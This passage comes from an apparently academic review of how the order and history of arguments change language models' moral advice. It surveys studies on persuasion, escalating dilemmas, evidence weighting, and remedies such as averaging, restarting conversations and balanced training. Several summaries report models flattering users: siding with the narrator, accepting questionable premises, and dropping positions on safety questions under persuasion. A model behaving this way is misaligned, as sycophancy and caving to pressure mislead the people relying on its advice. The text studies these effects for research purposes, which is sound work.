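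No published study seems to do all of this. *BayesBench* includes one necessary part, two routes through the same dispute, but gives the model different instructions for each. When the dispute arrives one aspect at a time, the model is told to judge who was in the wrong, and in the real conversation it is told to ask questions and not just agree. A difference in the verdicts could therefore come from the instructions rather than the route. The study also tests the model on the same dispute instead of a new one.

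### Debate, persuasion and reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measures models' stated views and actions before and after a long interaction. In each experiment, the researchers ask a model for its view or its choice of action, have it complete a task that adds text to its input, and then ask the same question again.

The experiments used four kinds of task. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers. In a persuasion task, one model spends ten rounds trying to change another's answer with one of five techniques: information, appeals to values, social norms, empathy, or the support of respected people. In a reading task, a model reads and summarises up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. In a research task, it finds such material online and summarises it.

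The debates and persuasion tasks covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions about whether a model should help with a suspicious request. In one dilemma, a city has to decide whether street artists may perform with loudspeakers while their permit is delayed by a backlog. The table shows how often a model's answer changed.

| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after persuasion with information | Action, after persuasion with information |
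|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

Every technique changed at least 60% of GPT-5's stated views. When asked instead to rate its agreement from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 27 to 36 points away from its original side, and Claude moved 14 to 20.

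Reading and research had smaller effects on 51 political questions, such as whether to support stricter gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views after reading and 10.8% after research, while GPT-5 changed 13.5% and 1.7%. Reading generally moved stated views toward the politics of the text.

The large shifts in the debates don't mean that GPT-5 would abandon most of its values in an ordinary conversation. The debates used questions on which the two models disagreed, so many were probably close calls, and the percentages combine moral dilemmas with safety questions. Some answers would also have changed if the questions had simply been asked again. That share may be small for GPT-5, since it changed only 1.7% of its stated political views after research, but its answers to the dilemmas could vary more.

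The study shows that a model's position depends on its history, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the route. A model that reads statistics for ten rounds receives different reasons from one that reads personal stories, so their final positions could differ even if both respond perfectly to reasons. And because the last stage repeats the original question, a changed answer could reflect a new judgment about that case without any wider change in priorities.

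One follow-up tested whether the political shifts came from arguments about the specific question asked. The researchers found the sentences in each text that were most closely related to a political question and masked up to 200 of them. After conservative texts, Grok 4's shift was 90% with the full text and between 83% and 90% with those sentences masked. The researchers conclude that the text's broader framing caused the shift, not specific information. However, when Grok 4 read only the related sentences, the shift was between 77% and 90%, so for Grok 4 at least, either part of the text was apparently enough to cause a shift. The masked texts may also have still contained relevant arguments, because a book that argues for small government can give a reason to oppose gun control without mentioning guns.

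### Stated views and actions

Whether actions or stated views changed more often depended on the model. In the table above, GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed their actions less often than their stated views, but after debates, Claude changed 40.0% of its actions and only 24.9% of its stated views. Measuring only Claude's stated views would have missed much of the change.

GPT-5's and Claude's stated views changed mostly in the early rounds of persuasion, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A short experiment could therefore miss changes in behaviour that a longer one would find. The choice of persuasion technique affected how many of GPT-5's stated views changed (61% to 73%) but had little effect on its actions (40% to 44%).

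Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured actions. For the moral dilemmas, they asked the model what it would decide in a role such as city official, and had GPT-5 mini classify the answer as supporting one side. In the street artists example, the model proposed a trial with sound limits, insurance and volunteer marshals, and GPT-5 mini counted this as letting the performance go ahead. It might have counted a slightly stricter compromise as the opposite action.

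Some political questions involved simulated tools. In one, the model works at a border checkpoint and denies entry to an applicant with missing documents. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who wants looser rules may still apply the current ones, so denying entry is poor evidence of a political view.

Reasoning can also create a gap between a model's stated opinion and its action. In the scenarios from *Principled Under Pressure* where following a rule hurts someone, reasoning first made models less likely to break the rule to protect that person, by 7.6 percentage points for OLMo 3 and 5.0 for Llama 3.1. If a researcher asks for a quick opinion but lets the model reason before it acts, the opinion and the action may differ only because of the reasoning.

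In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) kept the decision the same and changed only what preceded it. In one example, the model acts as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before deciding, the model reads about something good, neutral or bad that Alex did on another occasion. They combined 120 sets of these histories with 120 decisions and rotated the labels on the options, so a preference for a letter couldn't explain the results. The histories systematically changed the models' choices, depending on how good or bad the earlier deeds were.

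A route test could use decisions like these after a conversation about the shopper. The results are weaker evidence of a model's own values, because a model playing Alex may reasonably use his past to predict what he would do. The histories also describe different actions, whereas a route test would present the same arguments each time.

### Dilemmas that escalate

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) directly studied how models prioritize values. They used GPT-4o to write 3,302 stories, each with five dilemmas of increasing severity. In one story, you badly need money and find a wallet full of cash. A stranger demands it, and then another person says the cash was for a child's medical treatment. When you don't hand it over, that person threatens you, and finally a police officer orders you to give it up. At each step, the model reads the earlier steps and its own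 earlier choices, then chooses between two actions.

Three other models labelled each action with the value it served, such as care or loyalty. The preference score for a value is the share of times the model chose the action with that label, minus 0.5. A score of 0 means no preference, and a negative score means the model usually chose the other action.

Nine models took part, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of them kept the same broad order from beginning to end, with care first, fairness next and loyalty last. Care held steadiest, with scores between +0.13 and +0.24 at every step. Other preferences moved:

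| Model and value | Step 1 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fairness | +0.026 | +0.182 |
| GPT-4o, liberty | −0.232 | −0.164 |
| GLM-4-Air, loyalty | −0.232 | −0.314 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, sanctity | +0.020 | −0.083 |

Some direct comparisons between two values changed more. Llama 3 70B chose authority over liberty 62% of the time at the first step and 33% at the last.

The dilemmas changed along with the route, so these results don't show that the route changed the models' priorities. A police officer's order, for example, tests respect for authority differently from a stranger's demand. A check on story length shows how much the choice of dilemmas can matter. On samples of 100 stories, GPT-4o's first-step loyalty score was −0.02 in three-step stories and −0.22 in five-step stories, although the model had no earlier steps to read in either case. That difference is larger than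 the change from −0.22 to −0.31 over the whole five-step sequence.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that the models have no stable moral principles, because some of their preferences aren't transitive. Their main example doesn't support this. DeepSeek V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% and care over fairness 52%. The last preference is weak, but all three fit the ranking care, sanctity, fairness.

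A comparison in an appendix bears more directly on path dependence. Three of the models also answered the same dilemmas under two other conditions, with no history and with all five steps in one prompt. The table shows how often their choices under these conditions agreed with those in the main experiment and with each other.

| Model | One step at a time and all at once | One step at a time and no history | All at once and no history |
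|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.6% | 66.1% | 64.9% |
| Mistral | 90.4% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama | 88.9% | 59.6% | 59.9% |

Two random choices between two actions would agree about 50% of the time, so the history clearly made a large difference. The effect may be even larger than the table suggests, because the first step has no history to leave out and the model should get the same prompt either way. If the figures include that step and its answers always agreed, Mistral and Llama's agreement on the other four steps would be about 50%, or chance. But the history contains facts as well as earlier choices. Without it, for example, a model doesn't know how it came to be holding someone else's wallet.

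The first column gives the better evidence on routes because both versions contain the whole story by the last step. The choices differed in only 10% to 12% of cases, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often they would have differed if the same version were rerun, so the route may have had little or no effect. The versions also differ in content at the earlier steps, since a model that reads everything at once has already read the ending.

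The design may also have weakened the influence of the model's own choices, because the stories continue in the same way whatever it chooses. In the wallet story, the model is told at the start of the fourth step that it refused to hand over the wallet, even if it has just chosen to hand it over. Given this contradiction, the model might well follow the story and ignore its earlier choices.

### The same answer with a different readiness to change

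Readiness to be moved is hard to measure with moral arguments, because nobody knows exactly how much a good argument should change a verdict. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used a coin instead. The coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and the model has to predict the next toss. An ideal observer who starts out treating every possible chance as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, gives heads a probability of

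(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Starting from a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss lands heads, the probability rises to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the *content* of a belief. The belief's *weight* is the number of observations it counts for. Asking for the prediction reveals the content, but finding the weight requires adding new evidence and seeing how much the prediction changes.

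They did this by adding m new tosses and fitting the model's answers with

new prediction = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads).

The numbers a and S measure how strongly the answer follows the old and new tosses, and the weight is

w = m × a / S.

An ideal observer who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more gives the first group four times as much total weight as the second, so w = 16 × 4 = 64.

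The model received the original 64 tosses either as a *record*, which listed every outcome, or as a *summary*, which gave only the number of heads and tails. Both routes provide the same evidence for predicting the coin. Li and colleagues selected records and summaries after which a model's estimates differed by at most 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both.

In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Qwen3-32B responded about equally to both, though this depended on the question. The table shows the weights for four models when they estimated the number of heads in the next 100 tosses and when they gave the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would have a weight of 64 in every cell.

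| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Li and colleagues also split the same 64 tosses into sessions with separate headings, without changing their order. The tosses' weight in Qwen3.8-27B's prediction of the next outcome fell from 28 with one session to 9 with eight. This resembles splitting the shopper's arguments over several messages, although all the sessions were in one prompt and the model didn't reply between them.

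A matching final verdict doesn't prove that two routes have brought a model to the same state. The two transcripts always differ somewhat, so the test is whether the model gives the same answers later in both conversations.

Waiting or changing the subject may not reveal the difference. In another experiment, researchers used *steering*, which changes the numbers inside a model, to make it predict as if it had seen a different record of tosses. In two small models, a neutral passage about a library left the new prediction in place. Sixteen new tosses removed at least three quarters of the steered change, while ordinary records kept over 40% of their influence. So if a stance persists after unrelated questions, that is weak evidence of how it would hold up against a new argument.

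Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the amount of evidence behind an answer again each time they reread the text, instead of keeping a running count. This would explain why reasoning helped. When three of the models wrote down the old and new counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a record or a summary. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

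It is less clear what this means for moral arguments, which can't be reduced to a count. A program that replaces the shopper's conversation with "the user is leaning against buying" might preserve the model's advice but lose the reasons behind it, which could make the advice easier or harder to change. But the coin study mostly compares different ways of writing the evidence, so it doesn't show that reversing the order of two arguments changes how a model responds to a third.

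A medical experiment comes closer to testing this because it changes the order of the same evidence. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models diagnose cases as information arrives in stages. The researchers shuffled the evidence up to a certain point and kept everything after it the same. At that point, most models gave the possible diagnoses similar probabilities in both orders, with an average difference of 0.009 to 0.044 on a measure where 0 means identical. Yet the final diagnoses differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of these pairs.

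This would be expected if order had changed how the models responded to later evidence. Random variation could also account for some of it, and a small difference in probabilities can decide a close diagnosis. Across all pairs, 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes differed, but that includes cases in which a model gave its diagnosis before receiving all of the shuffled evidence.

Values may follow a similar pattern. *Model vs. User* compared four methods of steering Llama 3.1 8B in a trade-off between universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power. In one condition, all four methods moved the model toward power during the first three or four turns. By the seventh turn, the model favored universalism again with one method but still favored power with another. A test that stopped after the third turn would not have shown this difference.

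To test readiness on the shopper's dilemma, an experimenter could take transcripts from two routes that end with the same probability of advising her to buy. The experimenter would then add the same new argument to both, for instance that the workers have asked customers not to boycott the store. Half of the trials should use an argument against buying instead, because a route might make the model easier to move in only one direction. The experimenter would have to sample each transcript many times before matching them, because if two transcripts match only by chance in a few samples, their later answers will differ even if the new argument affects both equally.

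## Ways to make a model's position depend less on order

Developers can make a model's advice depend less on order without knowing exactly what causes the dependence. They can change how they question the model, how it processes its input, or how they train it. Most tests of these remedies use multiple-choice questions or tasks with a right answer, so it is less certain how much the remedies would help with moral advice.

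### Asking in several orders and averaging

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question with the arguments in every order and average the answers. Suppose a model advises the shopper to buy the sweatshop goods with probability 0.7 when the argument for buying comes last and 0.4 when it comes first. The average is

(0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55,

and the shopper gets this figure whichever argument she mentioned first. An average over all n! orders of n arguments can't depend on the order in which the user gave them, apart from sampling noise.

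Testing every order takes two runs for two arguments and 120 for five. If the five arguments come in separate messages and the model answers each one, every run takes six replies, for a total of 720. Developers therefore usually average over a sample of orders.

In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) measured how much averaging over orders helps. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to choose from a list of options and tested it on seven sets of questions. Its average accuracy was 10.4 percentage points higher than the share of questions it got right in every order they tried. Averaging over two random orders reduced this gap to 7.0 points, four orders to 5.0 and eight to 3.5. Each doubling of the number of orders removed about 30% of the gap, roughly the rate at which the error in an average of random samples shrinks. If the pattern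 continued, getting the gap below one point would take over a hundred runs per question.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, rotated the answer options, so that ABCD became BCDA, CDAB and DABC. In one example, a compressed model was asked which items would be most useful in a power failure. It chose the first option in each of the four orders, so it was right only once. But when its probabilities were averaged across the orders, the right answer, flashlights and batteries, got 38% and the runner-up 24%, because each option had benefited from the first position once.

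Averaging over four rotations reduced order dependence but didn't eliminate it. Khan and colleagues compared this average with an average over four rotations of the reverse order. The flip rate was 19% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, down from 42% without averaging, and 15% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, down from 28%. Rotation puts each option in every position once, but it mostly preserves which option follows which, since B directly follows A in three of the four orders. This may be why Liu and colleagues got slightly worse results from ten rotations than from eight random orders on questions with ten options.

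An average can also be stable and wrong. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3 model rose only from 49% to 55%. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gives models a moral questionnaire with the answer scale numbered in both directions and averages the scores. It claims only that the average doesn't depend on the direction of the scale, not that it is closer to the truth than either score.

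A method that takes less computation is to estimate a model's preference for each position once and subtract it from every later answer. Liu and colleagues tried two versions. One left the gap at 10.4 points and the other increased it to 12.5. They conclude that order affects different questions differently, so a single correction can't help much. A correction for the recency effect in moral advice would probably have the same problem. It could remove the average lean toward the last argument while correcting some dilemmas too much and others too little.

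### When an average hides a conflict

An average of 0.5 across the two orders can mean that the model recommends buying about half the time in each, or that it recommends buying 95% of the time in one and 5% in the other. In the first case, the shopper should hear that the choice is close. In the second, the model strongly favors one answer in each order, and the order determines which, so a report of "50%" describes neither result.

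Averaging makes even less sense for free-text advice. Combining "buy everything" and "buy nothing" into "buy half" would leave the charity short of supplies and still support the sweatshop.

A reversal can also suggest that two arguments are close in quality. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) had two Gemma 4 models judge which of two human-written arguments was better, using 15,000 pairs, each shown in both orders. The larger model reversed its choice on 16.6% of the pairs that people had rated nearly equal, but on only 2.6% of those with a clear favourite. A reversal is therefore a fairly good sign of a close case for the larger model, but a weaker one for the smaller model, whose rates were 35.1% and 22.7%.

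An application should therefore keep the separate answers as well as their average. If the difference between the orders is larger than the noise floor, the application could tell the shopper that the advice changes with the order and give the main reason for each answer. One answer may be based mainly on the charity's needs and the other on the workers' conditions. The shopper can then decide which matters more to her, which she would probably find more useful than being given a probability of 55%.

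### Starting again with all the arguments together

Another remedy is to copy the arguments from a long conversation into one neutral message and send it in a new conversation. For the shopper, the message could be: "A shopper needs supplies for a charity event and has a small budget. If she buys from the dollar store, the charity gets everything it needs. The goods come from sweatshops, so her money would support unethical labour. Should she buy them?"

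Putting all the arguments in one message in a new conversation should make a model's position depend less on their order. Tennant and colleagues found a clear recency effect when the arguments came in separate messages, but little or none when they came in one. In Shnaidman's experiments on user pressure, removing the history restored clean answers. A new conversation also removes the model's earlier replies. Models tend to rely too heavily on these, which *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* calls "context pollution".

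Tests on tasks with a right answer also support restarting the conversation. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), GPT-5 mini solved 92% of 100 coding tasks after a restart with consolidated instructions, compared with 83% when it kept the whole conversation, though this was a single trial. *ERGO* (2025) restarts a conversation automatically when the model's next-word predictions become less certain, and reports a 56.6% improvement over ordinary multi-turn conversations. The restart carries over only the user's messages, and the paper warns that this may discard information the model needs.

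Other methods restate the information without starting again. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that restating recovered most or all of the lost performance in systems that search documents, as long as the restated message also worked as a search query. In earlier experiments without document search, it recovered only part of the loss. *MT-OSC* (2026) condenses the chat history automatically. This significantly reduced the number of tokens but didn't significantly change performance, so shortening the history doesn't necessarily improve results. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to be a substitute for a restart either. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 lost about as much performance over several turns as models that didn't reason first.

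A restart costs only one more answer and the work of compiling the message, but the compiler has to make several decisions:

- A claim that the user has withdrawn should stay out, and a corrected budget should replace the old one.
- A sound point that the model raised, such as that the shopper doesn't know where the goods were made, should go in without the verdict the model gave at the time.
- The user's own leaning should go in only if she wants advice that fits her priorities.

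Copying the arguments is safer than summarising them. As the coin experiments showed, a summary can leave a model's current answer unchanged but alter how the model responds to new evidence. One argument still has to come first in the new message, so a careful developer would ask in both orders.

No study seems to have tested this procedure on moral conversations that were already under way. The DeepMind study comes closest, but its conversations were single messages from the start.

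### Letting a model read arguments as an unordered set

A developer who controls the model can keep the order of certain passages from affecting its output. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) does this with two changes to how a transformer processes its input. Suppose the shopper's description of her situation takes up positions 1 to 100. First, both arguments start at position 101. Second, the model can't use either argument when it processes the other. It can still use both when it processes the final question, which comes after them.

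To see why the order no longer matters, consider what attention computes for token i:

output = Σ M(i, j) × a(i, j) × v(j), summed over all tokens j.

Here v(j) is the information from token j, a(i, j) is its weight in the sum for token i, and M(i, j) is 1 if token i can attend to token j and 0 otherwise. A sum is the same in any order, so the order of the arguments can only matter through their position numbers or through M. With the two changes, swapping the arguments doesn't alter the position numbers or M, so every layer, and therefore the whole model, produces the same result for each token.

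The method works without training, but it gives the model an input unlike any it saw in training. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) addresses this by training models on such inputs. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, also retrain the model, and explain why the method needs both shared position numbers and blocked attention between statements. If one statement calls Paris great and another calls London awful, a model with shared position numbers alone can't tell which description belongs to which city. Blocking attention between the statements keeps each description with its city. Egressy and Stühmer also had to run their models at higher numerical precision, because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result.

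Liu and colleagues tested a version called *tree attention*. Applying it to their trained model removed all order dependence but lowered average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. When they also used it in training, accuracy was 67.9%, the same as with ordinary attention. Each training step took about 20% longer, but an answer still needed only one pass through the model. This method is clearly better than averaging for lists of options, where it is available.

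Processing items separately may not work as well for arguments as it does for multiple-choice options. Options rarely refer to each other, while a rebuttal often makes sense only next to the claim it answers. The model can still connect the arguments when it reads the final question, but it has had less chance to work out how they relate. Liu and colleagues tested a more extreme form of isolation, in which the model processed each option without seeing the question. Average accuracy fell to 60.5%. On questions with a negation, such as "which is not", it was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

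A real conversation can't be completely unordered. The words in each sentence need an order, and "my budget is now $500" has to come after the old budget. The model's replies are even harder to handle, because its reply to the sweatshop argument may refer to something it said about the charity, and putting the two exchanges side by side would separate the reply from what it refers to. A developer could put the user's arguments in a set and leave out the replies, but that is close to starting a new conversation. Someone also has to decide which passages belong in the set. Developers who can use a model only through an ordinary API can't change its attention.

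### Training on shuffled evidence

Training a model on the same examples with the options in different orders did little to reduce order dependence in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every order fell from 10.4 to 9.8 points after two rounds of shuffled training, and to 9.5 after four. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of questions also fell, from 59.5% to 57.1% after four rounds. The repetition probably caused much of the problem. After four rounds with the options in a fixed order, the gap was 14.2 points, so shuffling did help compared with the same amount of ordinary training.

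A developer can also train a model to imitate a reasoner for whom order doesn't matter. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, using a task in which a model recommends flights to a user over five rounds. In each round, the model picks one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. It can infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned from an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and another from the user's actual choices.

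The first version agreed with the Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases and the second in 69%. Shuffling the evidence from the first four rounds made no significant difference to either. The Bayesian training therefore improved the recommendations, but the other training also left accuracy stable under shuffling. Stable accuracy is a weaker result than stable answers, because a model can get different cases right in each order and still have the same average accuracy.

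Tsvilodub and colleagues also restricted the Bayesian-trained model's attention in two ways to find out how it combined the evidence. When they forced it to update its beliefs round by round, its agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell to 56%. When they let it gather the evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. This suggests that the model depends more on gathering the evidence at once than on a running update, which is what makes Gardiner's Anna favour the last friend she talks to. But both restrictions lowered agreement, so the model probably doesn't use either method alone.

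The same training would be hard to provide for moral advice. The Bayesian assistant can calculate its recommendation because the task defines every possible set of preferences and how each leads to a choice. There is no agreed way to calculate how much the sweatshop argument should change the shopper's decision.

Training can also penalise order effects directly, without anyone having to specify the right answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, include such a penalty in a method that is mainly about repetition. In their task, a model reads reports about a yes/no question. Some reports contain new evidence, while others only pass on an earlier report. If z is the model's log-odds of answering "yes", the order term in the training loss is the average of

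ρ(z(A then B) − z(B then A)),

where ρ grows with the size of the difference, whatever its sign. Other terms penalise the model for changing its answer after a mere repetition, or for changing it by the wrong amount after new evidence.

Adding the order term reduced the order effect by about 16%, from 0.0426 to 0.0359. If these figures are in log-odds, like the term itself, even the larger effect shifts an undecided model by only about one percentage point. But with the term, the model's answer drifted more after eight repetitions of old evidence (0.096 compared with 0.075). The comparison used a single training run, so neither difference is very certain.

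The full method helped much more with repetition. Compared with training on the target answers alone, it reduced the drift after eight repetitions by 89% to 91% in two models with about 4 billion parameters. The models still responded to new evidence, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore later reports. This could help when a user makes the same argument three times, but the training data labelled which reports were copies. In an ordinary conversation, the model would have to recognize repeated arguments without those labels.

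### Training a model to keep or change its answer

An order effect can grow if a model sticks to the answer it gave after the first argument or gives in to whoever spoke last. Some training methods address these tendencies rather than order itself.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the input for the next. The probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, even though the models had received no new evidence. This predictable drift violates the martingale property.

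Two methods reduced the drift. The first was to sample a few answers in separate runs and put them in the prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B answered repeatedly, it got 50% of commonsense questions right without these *seed answers* and 78% with five of them, the same as when it answered only once. The second method was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched the ones it would settle on later. This reduced the drift further, and the two methods worked best together.

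According to the paper, the training stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct. The training also didn't involve competing arguments. If the order of the arguments has already led the model to favour buying, training it to be consistent with its own answers might make that preference more stable.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes *persuasion-balanced training*, which tries to teach a model when to change its answer. Two small models debated trivia questions, writing several alternative replies at each turn to create a tree of possible conversations. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, and its score was that point plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using as many examples of accepting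 a good correction as of resisting a bad one.

Llama 3.1 70B improved only when it was trained both to resist bad challenges and to accept good ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it got 58% of answers right before training and 75% after this balanced training, but only 32% after training just to resist and 54% after training just to accept. Tan and colleagues later found a similar advantage for balanced training with DuET-PD.

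Balanced training also reduced the effect of who spoke first. When Llama 3.1 70B discussed questions with the weaker 8B model, the pair did worse if the 70B model started. The accuracy gap between the two speaking orders was 82.1% of the gap between the two models working alone, and it fell to 17.8% after balanced training of the 70B model. Whether a smaller model trained this way changed its answer depended mostly on the plausibility it assigned to the two answers, not on how confident either speaker sounded.

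This is encouraging because the model became both harder to mislead and easier to correct. But the scores depend on an answer key, which moral dilemmas don't have. Changing the speaking order also changes which model responds first, so the result doesn't show that the model would treat two opposing arguments the same way in either order.

### Rewarding good moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to train a model's moral judgment without an answer key. They rewarded the model for the quality of its arguments because they thought that learning to argue well might also teach it to judge well.

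The researchers took dilemmas from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*, and expressed each as a premise and two duties. A logic program checked whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed. The researchers combined each of these 156 with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, to produce 780 training prompts.

For each prompt, a small Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers. The same model judged all 28 pairs in both orders. If it preferred a different answer when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like the ones that won.

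The table shows the results on tests that weren't part of the training. The last column is for the original model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reversed by option order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
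| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Correct moral chosen for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The reversals come from 680 ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice, a collection of moral choices between two actions. Moral sycophancy means siding with whichever person in a conflict is telling the story. Accepting the user's framing means taking a questionable premise for granted. If the shopper says she has no choice but to use the dollar store, for example, a model that accepts this won't suggest borrowing the supplies.

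Training more than halved the reversals, but it didn't improve the model's judgment on any of the other measures. Moral sycophancy barely changed, and accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points. The model also accepted users' framings more often. Because the model had scored its own answers on this measure, the researchers had a larger model rescore them, and its scores also showed an increase.

The model largely learned a style, using "must" and "should" much more often and explaining less with words like "because" and "though". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the premise that is easiest to find, usually the one the user supplied.

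Some of the improvement in consistency may come from the model becoming more decisive rather than from a weaker order effect. Because the model's answers were sampled at random, two runs can disagree even when the order is the same. If the model gives its preferred verdict 92% of the time, this noise floor is about 15%, but at 97% it is only about 6%. That difference could account for most of the fall in reversals even if order mattered as much as before.

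The improvement also didn't extend to the closely related task of judging pairs of human-written arguments. Changing the order of the arguments reversed the trained model's choice in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training. Two variants of the training, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's reasoning, reduced reversals on MoralChoice about as much as the main version but produced more sycophantic models. All three runs used the same small model, so a larger one might respond differently.

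Adding the four worked examples took almost no effort and made the original model even more consistent, and less sycophantic. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. It also called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from five, and a model that gave this answer to every dilemma would never reverse a verdict.

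## What order dependence shows about responsiveness to reasons

Testing whether a model's advice changes with the order of the arguments does not establish whether the model is weighing them, since it may ignore them and give the same advice in every order, or weigh them and still be affected by the order. Interpreting an order effect therefore requires an account of what it means for a view to depend on reasons. Philosophers developed an influential one to explain when people are responsible for what they do.

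### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue in "Moral Responsibility for Actions", a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that produced it was *reasons-responsive*. Reasons-responsiveness combines *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, with *reactivity*, the capacity to choose and act on them. A smoker who knows that smoking is killing them but can't stop is receptive to that reason but not reactive to it.

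Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the test for receptivity to reasons with an example. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. You were at least weakly receptive to reasons if you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But if you would not have recognised $6 million as a sufficient reason too, it would be hard to believe that you understood the reason at all. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the situations in which a person recognises reasons to form an *understandable pattern*.

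They ask much less of reactivity. The person only has to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible situation, because they think that anyone who can react to one reason can react to any. Requiring people always to act on sufficient reasons would excuse everyone who acts against their better judgment. But requiring only one such situation would be too lenient for receptivity. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets this weak standard but doesn't seem responsible on that basis.

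### From responsibility to changes of view

Applying this to a model's change of view removes some of the difficulties. We don't have to decide whether the model deserves blame, and the reaction to look for is a changed verdict, or a changed order to a supplier if the model can act. The possible situations are also easier to examine, because an experimenter can add a reason to the shopper's conversation and read the new answer, whereas we can only imagine what you would have done about a $5 million ticket.

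A remaining difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* says it is unclear how to identify the mechanism behind an AI system's action or tell whether that mechanism is sensitive to reasons. An order experiment avoids this problem by treating the whole model as the mechanism. It keeps the weights, settings and instructions the same and changes only the order of the user's texts, so it measures the model's behavior without explaining what produces it.

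The standard also becomes stricter, in that a view that responds to reasons should change when the relevant reasons change and stay the same when only irrelevant features do. The requirement of an understandable pattern already covers part of this. A model that treats the sweatshop argument as decisive when it comes last, but not when it comes first, is a little like the concertgoer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million.

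Some philosophers would object that models don't respond to reasons in any sense. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model's outputs come from a learned probabilistic mapping and are not guided by reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) in effect replies that weak responsiveness is enough for agency and that current models arguably show some. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that a system trained against a fixed reward could fit the functional description of responsiveness but lack the process that constitutes it.

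Order experiments can't settle this dispute, since Keshet's objection would apply equally to a model with no order effects. They can only test responsiveness in the functional sense, which is whether the verdict changes when it should and not otherwise. This sense also matters most to a shopper who wants good advice.

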